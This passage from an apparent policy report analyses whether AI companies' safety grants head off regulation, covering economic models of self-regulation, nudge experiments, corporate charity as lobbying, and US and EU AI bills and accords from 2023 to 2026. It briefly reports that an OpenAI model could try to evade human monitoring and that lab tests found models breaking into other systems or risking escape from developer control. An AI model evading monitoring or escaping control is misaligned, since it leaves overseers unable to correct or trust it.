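A fund that lowered the chance of the law from 30% to 29.5% would break even on its political effect alone.

This calculation assumes that the company cares only about average outcomes, pays both costs at about the same time, and gets nothing else from the programme. The last assumption is too strict, because the company may also get useful research. If that research is worth $4 million to the company, the political effect needs to be worth only the other $6 million, which requires a fall of 0.3 percentage points.

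*C* also has to be the law's net cost to the company, because the company may recover some of what it spends on compliance if the law reassures its customers or burdens its rivals more. A company that would gain from the law overall has no reason to prevent it.

The calculation also changes if one company pays while several benefit. Suppose the $2 billion falls equally on four companies, and each would lose $500 million. A company that paid the whole $10 million would need the chance of the law to fall by two percentage points to break even, and the other three would benefit for free. If all four pay $2.5 million into a pooled fund, each breaks even at half a percentage point again.

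Delaying the law also saves money. If the law would cost $200 million a year, a delay of about 18 days would recoup the $10 million.

These numbers don't show that grants lower the chance of a law, though they make pre-emption look like a bargain. A fall of half a percentage point would prevent one law in every 200 attempts, which is too small an effect to detect by watching legislatures. Grants could also make a law more likely, because a grant that produces a workable test removes a common objection to making that test compulsory. And a company that wants to stop a law might do better to spend the $10 million on lobbyists.

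A grant that makes a law slightly less likely can still leave the public better off. If the law were worth $10 billion to the public, making it half a percentage point less likely would cost the public $50 million on average. The public would gain overall if the research funded by the grant prevented more than $50 million of harm.

### Giving the public enough to stay at home

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can prevent a law by restraining themselves. The model depends on political action taking effort and money. People who want a law have to find one another, learn about the subject and pay for a campaign, and they may decide it isn't worth the trouble.

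The companies move first and choose how far to restrain themselves, for example by cutting pollution. The public then decides whether to organise. If it does, both sides try to influence the government, which sets a rule. If it doesn't, the public gets only what the companies have done voluntarily. It will stay out of politics when:

value of the voluntary action ≥ value of the law − cost of getting the law

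Suppose a strict pollution law is worth $100 million to the public and a campaign for it would cost $40 million. The public would be $60 million better off with the campaign. If the companies voluntarily make a cut in pollution worth slightly more than $60 million, the campaign is no longer worthwhile. If campaigning cost $90 million, a cut worth slightly more than $10 million would be enough. If it cost more than $100 million, nobody would campaign, so the companies wouldn't need to make any cut.

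In this model, companies keep the public out of politics by treating it better than they otherwise would, whereas a company usually keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry look unprofitable.

The public gains slightly in these examples, because it gets a little over $60 million without a campaign, and a successful campaign would have left it with exactly $60 million. The companies also gain, because they avoid both the stricter law and the fight over it. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which self-regulation makes everyone better off, counting the costs of influencing policy.

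That result depends on people knowing what the voluntary action is worth. If the public thinks a cut is worth $60 million when it is really worth $10 million, it doesn't push for a law and loses $50 million. The public can also lose if the companies stop the voluntary action once a law is no longer likely, since people would have to organise again. And the people who decide against a law may not be the ones who would suffer without it, so a busy legislator could accept a weak programme that the workers or patients at risk would have rejected.

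To test their theory, Maxwell and colleagues looked at releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, since existing members can organise more easily. Companies cut their releases where the threat grew. This supports the first half of the theory, that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, though conservation-minded places may also have pickier customers or stricter inspectors, which could lead companies to pollute less. The finding is weaker evidence for the second half, that this restraint prevents the law.

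Companies also have other reasons to act voluntarily. Lyon, one of the model's three creators, mentions in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a symptom of wasteful production, in which case cutting it also cuts costs. An AI company may likewise fund better tests simply because it wants to use them.

Later models are less reassuring for the public. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds activists who can boycott a company. The possibility of self-regulation helps the activists when there is no regulator, because a boycott can force the company to change, but it helps the company when there is one, because the company restrains itself to pre-empt public rules. Self-regulation saves administrative costs in the model but causes delays. A delay may be tolerable for packaging waste, but much less so for a technology that changes completely within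 two or three years.

De Bettignies and Robinson argue that companies able to influence the law sometimes do best by lobbying for a bad rule and then profiting from acting responsibly under it, partly because socially responsible employees value the chance to correct the harm. Corporate responsibility can therefore raise or lower social welfare, depending on how much it costs to capture the political process. By this reasoning, an AI company could lobby against a testing law and then recruit idealistic researchers to do voluntarily what the law would have required.

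Maxwell and colleagues' model also implies that a small grant shouldn't prevent a valuable law if the public is well informed. A fund that produces perhaps $50 million of benefits is a poor substitute for a law worth $10 billion, unless getting the law would cost almost as much as it is worth. A $10 million grant would probably do little to prevent such a law unless people overestimated the grant's benefits.

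The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita worry about this kind of mistake. They argue that corporate promises to look after workers and communities raise "illusory hopes" and could deflect pressure for laws to protect those groups (quoted in Kovvali, 2023, *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform*). Experiments can test whether people react this way.

### What experiments found

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voluntary environmental programmes affect voters, activists and government officials, three groups that might demand a law. They reached the activists with help from the conservation group Audubon. An earlier version of the study covered six environmental issues, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

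Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, so one company that refuses to join can undermine the strategy for the rest. Malhotra (Stanford GSB, 2019) explained that companies may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves and that onerous rules are unnecessary.

A second set of experiments used a government measure instead of a corporate one. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, reduce support for stronger policies. Their nudge would have signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. The stronger policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

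In the first experiment, 201 people made a hypothetical policy decision. Some could introduce the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them chose the tax. The others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Only 55% of them chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge, even though they didn't have to give up the tax to get the nudge.

| Experiment | Support for the carbon tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
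|---|---|---|
| First test | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, tax described as painful | 46% | 38% |
| Green nudge, tax described as painful | 45% | 26% |
| Pension nudge, tax described as painful | 44% | 44% |
| Policies presented one after the other | 61% | 43% |
| Same test with public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
| Final test, no extra information | 70% | 60% |

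Support for the carbon tax fell whenever the nudge concerned energy. The drops of eight to ten points were individually too small to rule out chance, but a combined analysis of the environmental experiments found a clear effect. A nudge that enrolled workers in a pension plan did not change support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies at once. Support for expanding the social security tax fell from 59% to 41% when it was paired with the pension nudge.

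The graduates matter most for the claim about regulation. Nearly all 641 had a master's degree or a doctorate, and more than half had held a job in which they influenced policy. Despite this expertise, their support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points when they considered the nudge first.

People in the first experiment rated the nudge and the tax about equally effective, although the tax would cut emissions much more. A small grant could prevent a valuable law only if people made a similar mistake. In the last experiment, the researchers told one group how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%, and support for the nudge hardly changed. Telling people that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes raised support for the tax about as much.

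Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, asked whether people wanted a law to require practices that companies had already announced, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Their two studies found that the announcements could instead increase support for a law, though the effect varied with people's politics. A company's change of practice may alert people to a problem they hadn't thought needed regulation.

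The two results may both be right, because the studies asked about different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programmes. A total ban, for example, may look excessive if packaging companies have already cut their plastic a little. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone do what some companies already did, and a law that requires cage-free eggs looks practicable once a large restaurant chain has switched to them.

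By that reasoning, a company that already tests every model before release makes a testing law easier to pass. The company may even want the law, since its rivals would then have to pay for testing too. A grant to a university is more like the small cut in plastic, because the company does something about the problem without doing what the law would require.

### Charity in the right congressional district

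Money can also influence policy without changing public opinion. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether large American companies give to charity in ways that please politicians who are useful to them, using data on 324 corporate foundations from 1998 to 2014. The average foundation gave nearly $6 million a year to about 125 recipients.

A member of Congress can take credit for a local charity's work, so a gift to the charity may also please the member. In 2010, while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a congressman who sat on the House Financial Services Committee.

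One such gift proves nothing, so the economists looked for a pattern. Companies' lobbyists have to disclose the issues they work on, and committee assignments show which politicians deal with those issues. The economists counted how many of a company's issues each representative's committees covered, and tracked the company's gifts to charities in that representative's district.

The study compared each company's giving in a district with its own giving there at other times, so a long-standing pattern of giving in its home town couldn't explain the results. It also accounted for changes that affected all companies' giving to a district in the same period. When a district's representative became more relevant to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities there. When representatives left Congress, gifts to their districts fell and later recovered. Donations from the companies'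 political action committees (PACs), which fund election campaigns, followed the same patterns.

A non-profit was also more than four times as likely to receive a corporate foundation grant if a politician sat on its board, after adjusting for its state, size and field.

To estimate how much charity was political, the economists compared how strongly the two kinds of giving reacted. For each 1% rise in the number of issues a representative covered, PAC donations rose by about 0.637% and charitable gifts by about 0.040%. If PAC donations are entirely political, and the political part of charity reacts just as strongly, then:

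0.040 ÷ 0.637 = 6.3%

The political share, 6.3% of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014, comes to $1.13 billion, or about a third of federal lobbying expenditure that year. The estimate is sensitive to the second assumption. If a committee seat raises the value of a PAC donation by twice as much as it raises the value of a charitable gift, the political share doubles to 12.6%. Even then, about 87% of corporate charity isn't political, and the study didn't measure what companies got in return for that portion.

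### Grantees who write to regulators

The second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), more directly addresses whether grants influence rules. American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule for public comment and consider the comments before finalising it. A regulator may reasonably give an argument more weight when it comes from both a manufacturer and an apparently independent charity, but may not know that the manufacturer has given the charity money.

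The economists collected almost a million comments that organisations submitted between 2003 and 2016. They matched the comments with tax records of corporate grants and compared each firm and grantee with the same pair in other years. A grantee was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a firm if the firm had donated to it in the previous year. For about 10% of the average firm's comments, a non-profit it had recently supported also commented on the same rule.

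They then used software to compare the texts. A grantee's comment resembled its donor's more closely than other non-profits' comments did, and the resemblance was greatest in the year after the donation. They also used the software to check that donor and grantee weren't using similar words to argue opposite sides. When a recent grantee had commented as well as the donor, the agency's explanation of its final rule used language closer to the donor's comment.

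Grantees may change their stated views in exchange for money. Bertrand and colleagues mention a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the evidence as "unclear".

The more innocent explanation is that companies fund groups that already agree with them, which gives those groups the time and staff to comment. The timing makes this less plausible, since a firm would have to fund a group just as a rule came up on which the two happened to agree. Even so, the funding could mislead a regulator who didn't know about it, because the sympathetic groups would comment more often while equally good groups on the other side stayed silent.

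An agency can discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it, so similar language in a final rule doesn't prove that the donor got the rule it wanted. But the donors seem at least to have received more of the regulators' attention.

### Would AI grants work the same way?

The experiments are most relevant to AI grants that address the same danger as the law. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers are unlikely to weaken support for a law on testing AI models for biological weapons risks. The AI Safety Fund is a more plausible substitute for such a law because it pays for those tests.

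People would also have to believe that the grant achieves a lot. A $10 million fund may sound large to voters who don't know how small it is compared with the donors' research budgets. The last carbon tax experiment suggests that telling them this could remove most of the political effect without making the grants less popular.

Malhotra and colleagues' finding about industry-wide programmes suggests that a pooled fund is more effective at heading off regulation than one company's grants. But the AI Safety Fund's four corporate donors didn't include Meta or xAI, so a legislator could reasonably ask what the fund would do about those two companies.

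Grants may be a weaker substitute for regulation than the programmes in these experiments, because paying for research doesn't restrain the company. A polluter that joins a voluntary programme promises to pollute less, but an AI company that funds a university can still release its next model as planned. Voluntary promises about testing or release, such as those that companies made at the White House in 2023, are therefore closer to the programmes that Malhotra and colleagues tested.

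The carbon tax also costs voters money directly, while an AI testing law would mostly cost the companies, so voters may have less need for a painless alternative to the law. The evidence is mixed. Describing the tax as more painful lowered support for it but didn't increase the nudge's effect, though people who heard that the revenue could cut other taxes supported the tax more.

AI safety grants could even increase demand for a law. A company that funds research on whether its product could help someone start a pandemic publicly acknowledges that the danger is worth studying. SecureBio's finding that an OpenAI model outscored most expert virologists gives legislators a better argument for regulation than any press release about the fund. Dana and Nadler's explanation that corporate action alerts people to a problem seems at least as plausible for AI safety grants as it does for eggs.

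The evidence on charity probably applies least to technical grants. A mathematician working on alignment theory is unlikely to comment on a federal rule, and foreign researchers have no representative in Congress. OpenAI's policy grants are much more like those in *Hall of Mirrors*, since recipients such as the Tax Foundation and the Progressive Policy Institute exist partly to influence policy. If they comment on AI rules, they should tell the regulator about OpenAI's funding.

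The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are more like the local gifts in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*. Hundreds of American non-profits have received the grants, and a representative could easily take credit for a better legal aid office or music archive. This doesn't show that the foundation chose recipients for political reasons. Anyone could check by matching the recipients' districts with their representatives' committee seats, although two rounds of grants may be too few to reveal a pattern.

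A cheap survey could also test the effect on public opinion. Researchers could describe a proposed AI testing law to three random groups of voters. The first would hear only about the law, the second would also hear about a $10 million industry safety fund, and the third would hear about the fund and how it compares with the companies' research spending. If support for the law were lower in the second group than in the other two, the fund would be affecting opinion in the same way as the green nudge. The same test with legislative staff would be harder to arrange but more useful, because they help decide whether a bill gets a hearing.

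## Grants and AI legislation from 2023 to 2026

AI companies have announced several of their largest safety funds within days of an important political event. They announced the AI Safety Fund, for example, a week before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. This timing fits the claim that companies use grants to hold off laws, but it also fits the explanation that companies make announcements when people are paying attention. The companies' requests to lawmakers and their spending on elections are better evidence of what they wanted.

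### Six announcements and their dates

| Fund announcement | Political event nearby | Gap | Another reason for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, 25 October 2023 | US executive order on AI, 30 October; Bletchley Park summit, 1–2 November | 5 and 7 days | The Frontier Model Forum was introducing its first director |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, 14 December 2023 | EU negotiators' deal on the AI Act, 8–9 December | 5 days | The Superalignment team published its first results that day |
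| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Same week | The UK AI Security Institute was naming its first 60 projects |
| Google DeepMind's multi-agent call, 11 June 2026 | OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law, 2 June | 9 days | AI agents were becoming more common |
| OpenAI's cyberdefence programme, 3 September 2026 | White House accord, 29 September | 26 days | OpenAI launched a new model that day |
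| Anthropic's share pledge, 18 October 2026 | Leak of Anthropic's draft AI bill, 16 October; US midterm elections, 3 November | 2 and 16 days | Anthropic was about to list its shares |

Four of the six came within a week of a political event, but AI politics is so busy that chance alone would produce many such matches. Suppose a year has 12 notable political events about AI, on random dates. The chance that an announcement on a random day falls within a week of at least one of them is:

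1 − (1 − 15 ÷ 365)^12 = 40%

The 15 days are the day of the event, the seven days before it and the seven days after. At that rate, at least four of six announcements would fall within seven days of an event about 18% of the time. With 24 events a year, which is probably closer to the actual number for 2026, this would happen 62% of the time.

Almost anything a company announced in June 2026 would have looked political, because so much was already happening in AI policy. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a single week at the start of that month in which the White House issued an executive order on AI and OpenAI published its blueprint the next day. In the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, and two members of Congress were circulating a draft bill.

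The Institute for Security and Technology, Khan's employer, published this close reading of OpenAI's blueprint on 18 June. Two months later, OpenAI named the institute as one of its 14 policy grantees. The analysis came first, so the grant can't have shaped it, but readers of the institute's next paper on OpenAI's proposals should know about the grant.

Anthropic's planned flotation is a simpler explanation for the timing of its share pledge than the embarrassing leak two days earlier. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was planning to list as soon as November, and a company usually has to settle who owns its shares before it sells them to the public. The pledge looks the most suspicious because it came so soon after the leak, but a company can't arrange to give away 5% of itself in two days, and Politico chose when to publish the leaked bill. At most, Anthropic could have moved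 the announcement forward.

The launch of OpenAI's Astra model also explains its cyberdefence programme more directly than any bill does. OpenAI announced the programme on the same day it unveiled Astra, which it said could at times try to evade human monitoring, according to The Straits Times. A week earlier, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies had warned that time was running short to strengthen cyberdefences. A billion dollars of help for defenders made the launch easier to justify.

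Within a week of the AI Safety Fund's announcement, President Biden issued an executive order that told developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The EU reached its deal on the AI Act six weeks later. The fund could hardly have stopped either one, because officials had been preparing both for months. Any effect on legislation would be more likely to show up over the following years, in bills that legislators weakened or never introduced.

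### Positions on the bills

The first big American test was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

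Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paid into the AI Safety Fund, yet they took different sides on the most important AI bill of that year. Contributing to the fund therefore did not predict a company's position.

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, was milder. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and noted that it would formalise what several companies already did. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

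New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after narrowing it until it resembled SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version while calling for a federal law.

TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied in Europe to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act's strict "high-risk" category. The final Act puts separate duties on developers of these models. In 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary code that explains how to meet those duties. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

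The companies have also argued about whether a federal law should override state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI bills. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A year later, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

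### The leaked bill

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each frontier company and its models. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

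The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists the main differences. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the easiest audit at the lowest price. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but the draft didn't tell it to consider the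 harm from leaving the model available. Both bills would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. But under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later.

Hashim read the draft as "Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns", but credited it with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic defended the draft as a version of the framework it had promoted since June, but promised to revise the wording on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that the team had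 gone further than intended, and that he hadn't read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

This episode is a better example of a company trying to shape regulation than any of its grants, because funding university research can't achieve anything as specific as the draft would have. If Congress had adopted it, Anthropic would have been subject to a federal law, but the law would have had narrow powers and replaced several state laws.

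### Has anyone used a grant as an argument?

The most direct evidence that grants replace regulation would be a company or legislator saying that safety grants make a law unnecessary. No such public statement seems to have surfaced between 2023 and 2026. A systematic search of hearing transcripts and lobbying letters might find one, but it would miss anything said in private meetings, which leave no transcript.

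The Frontier Model Forum came closest to using safety funding as an argument against regulation in 2023, when it presented the AI Safety Fund as part of how its members were keeping a voluntary White House commitment. It didn't argue that governments should hold back from regulating. The companies intended to keep the White House commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues, which suggests the commitments weren't meant to replace regulation.

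Companies have openly offered things other than research grants in exchange for lighter regulation. In both of its 2025 proposals, OpenAI asked for lighter regulation in return for cooperation with officials or joining a code of practice, and neither proposal included grants.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. His reasons also had nothing to do with corporate grants, though he did mention risk guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing. Politicians can evidently cite ongoing research when they reject a bill, but in this case a government body was doing the research.

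Some opponents also argued that the science wasn't ready. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, objected that SB 1047 relied on standards and tests that didn't yet exist. Safety grants weaken that objection over time by funding the missing tests, but in the short run a legislator could cite the grants as a reason to wait for the results.

### Election money

Companies and executives can try to influence AI laws by funding super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act.

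Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta runs its own political groups and by that month was preparing to spend about $65 million on state elections.

| Donor | Campaign money | Outside safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $20 million to Public First Action | Unpublished part of the AI Safety Fund's $10–12 million |
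| Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025 | No published personal grants; OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project |
| Meta | About $65 million planned for state elections | No programme with a published sum |

Campaign money from these three donors totals about $110 million, nearly three times the $37.5 million in cash from all the company grant programmes since 2023. The campaign figures stop in February 2026, nine months before the midterms, so the final totals can only be larger. Brockman's donations are personal, not OpenAI's, but OpenAI's reported pledge of $10 million for a child-safety bill in California is larger than its grant to the Alignment Project.

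Anthropic gave Public First Action about twice as much as all the AI Safety Fund's donors promised in 2023. If Anthropic contributed an equal share of that fund, one-eighth of $10 million, its political donation was 16 times as large as its contribution to the fund.

This comparison makes it less likely that grants are the companies' main way of influencing laws. Grants could still have a political effect, because a legislator under pressure from a campaign group can cite a grant as a respectable reason to vote no. A large political donation also doesn't show that the donor opposes regulation. Anthropic's money went to people who want more regulation, though perhaps of a kind that suits Anthropic.

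### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control.

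First, each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. This monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as well as models that break into other systems, which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently reported in their own tests. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

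The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
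| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and its last promise is only an aim. It also has no legal force. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the text makes "every company" responsible "for developing its own technology safely". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "all self-regulating", and that he was considering a committee of about ten people to watch the industry but did not say what powers it would have.

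Even so, the accord is much more like regulation than a grant is, because a law on frontier AI might well also require an internal safety team, an outside audit and a responsible board committee. Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditor. By contrast, OpenAI has no further obligations under its grant to the Alignment Project once it has paid.

Companies decide separately whether to pay for outside research and whether to accept limits on their own conduct. Microsoft helped finance the AI Safety Fund but isn't among the accord's six signatories, while Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord but weren't among the fund's original donors.

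The accord is the best candidate for a voluntary action that replaced a law, because officials presented it as an alternative to regulation. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But Trump had already dismissed calls for new AI rules, so the White House probably wouldn't have backed a strict law even without the accord. In that case, the accord added some safeguards without replacing a law.

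The accord could also make a later law easier to pass. It states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. If all six companies have auditors by January, they would struggle to convince the new Congress that hiring one is impossible.

### Amodei and Sacks

Amodei was cautious at the signing, saying that the means of addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion". Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei proposed binding rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for legislation:

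1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test and audit them.
3. Evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without people in control.
5. Government must be able to pace the frontier as a whole.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, arguing that a pause is infeasible, would let authoritarian states get ahead and would give up large benefits.

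In the essay, Amodei presents voluntary action as preparation for law. Anthropic had already invited evaluators to work inside the company, and he describes its other unilateral measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise. This is part of what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. For example, job candidates who choose Anthropic tell the companies they turn down which practice persuaded them.

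*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. None of his five principles involves giving money to outside researchers. Anthropic has just pledged shares worth about $70 billion to the public benefit, but Amodei evidently doesn't think that gifts can replace regulation.

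David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". The term normally means that an industry gains control of its regulator, but Sacks uses it to argue that Anthropic exploits fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, describes how the argument intensified in August. The DMV is the American office that licenses drivers and is known for its long queues. Sacks predicts that AI models would queue for approval in the same way while China continued without such delays.

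Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn agrees with Amodei on this point. He notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them, although big chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

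Sacks's charge and the claim that grants replace regulation rest on opposite assumptions about what companies want. If Anthropic wants strict rules in order to hurt its rivals, it has no reason to spend money preventing them. The leaked bill doesn't fit Sacks's account well, because a company trying to overload its competitors with paperwork wouldn't let evaluators certify themselves. The bill fits better with a company that wants some federal law but fears what a hostile government might do with a strong one.

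The November principles would restrict Anthropic more, since limits on the pace of development affect the fastest company first, but such limits can also protect that company's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for slowing it down, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf and Amodei agree that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but disagree about how much say the winner of that competition should have in the remedy.

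### Tegmark's case for an "FDA for AI"

The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index gave every company a D or an F for existential safety. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the institute, blames weak safety practices on a lack of regulation and complains that AI is "less regulated than sandwiches". He argues in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) that even a company with the best intentions has an incentive to release a product before its competitor does instead of taking the time to make it safe. Tegmark wants something like the Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies prove that a medicine is safe before they can sell it.

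If Tegmark is right, grants can't fix the problem because they don't change the race between companies, and only a rule that binds every competitor would.

The institute's grades offer a rough test of regulation, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026, between two editions of the index. The best overall grade was a C+ in both editions, while xAI and DeepSeek fell from the D range to an F. These grades don't suggest that the law improved safety, but it had been in force for only five months when the later edition stopped collecting evidence. It also mostly requires disclosure, which is very different from the approval system Tegmark wants. Mistral, which is based in France and subject to the EU's much broader AI Act, also got an F.

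Publicity has had some effect without any law. Tegmark said that companies had begun to take the index more seriously, and Meta, the only American company that hadn't answered the survey in 2025, answered it in 2026. But answering a survey costs a company little, and Tegmark's argument is about expensive precautions.

### Shield, groundwork or neither

The argument that grants could help to prevent regulation rests on two documented events. In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum counted a grant fund towards a voluntary commitment. In 2026, the White House presented voluntary commitments as an alternative to regulation. But these events were three years apart, under different presidents, and the 2026 accord doesn't rely on grants.

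There is more evidence that companies' voluntary safety work prepares the way for law, although most of it concerns their conduct rather than their grants. SB 53 required the kind of safety framework that several companies had already published voluntarily. Grants can help too. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both depend on outside evaluators, who will need good tests, and the AI Safety Fund has paid for some.

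The third view, that grants have made no difference to legislation, fits the main events best. The $10 million AI Safety Fund existed both when Newsom vetoed one bill and when he signed a milder one the following year. Federal legislation stalled under a president and a Republican Congress that were reluctant to regulate, which is enough to explain the delay. The companies' open opposition, draft bills and election spending are also more obvious influences than their grants.

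Grants could still matter when a few votes decide a clause, and nobody has studied the bills closely enough to rule that out. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have joined calls for AI legislation, so companies will soon have more reason to look for arguments against a strict law. A lobbyist citing a research fund in a hearing, or an amendment exempting companies that pay into one, would be the first direct evidence that grants shield companies from regulation.

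## Compulsory contributions to safety research

A legislature can set by law how much each company must pay for safety research and have a body that the companies don't control spend the money. No country seems to do this for AI yet. Britain has done it for gambling since 2025. In the United States, the government and the car industry have jointly paid for research on air pollution since 1980.

### Britain's gambling levy

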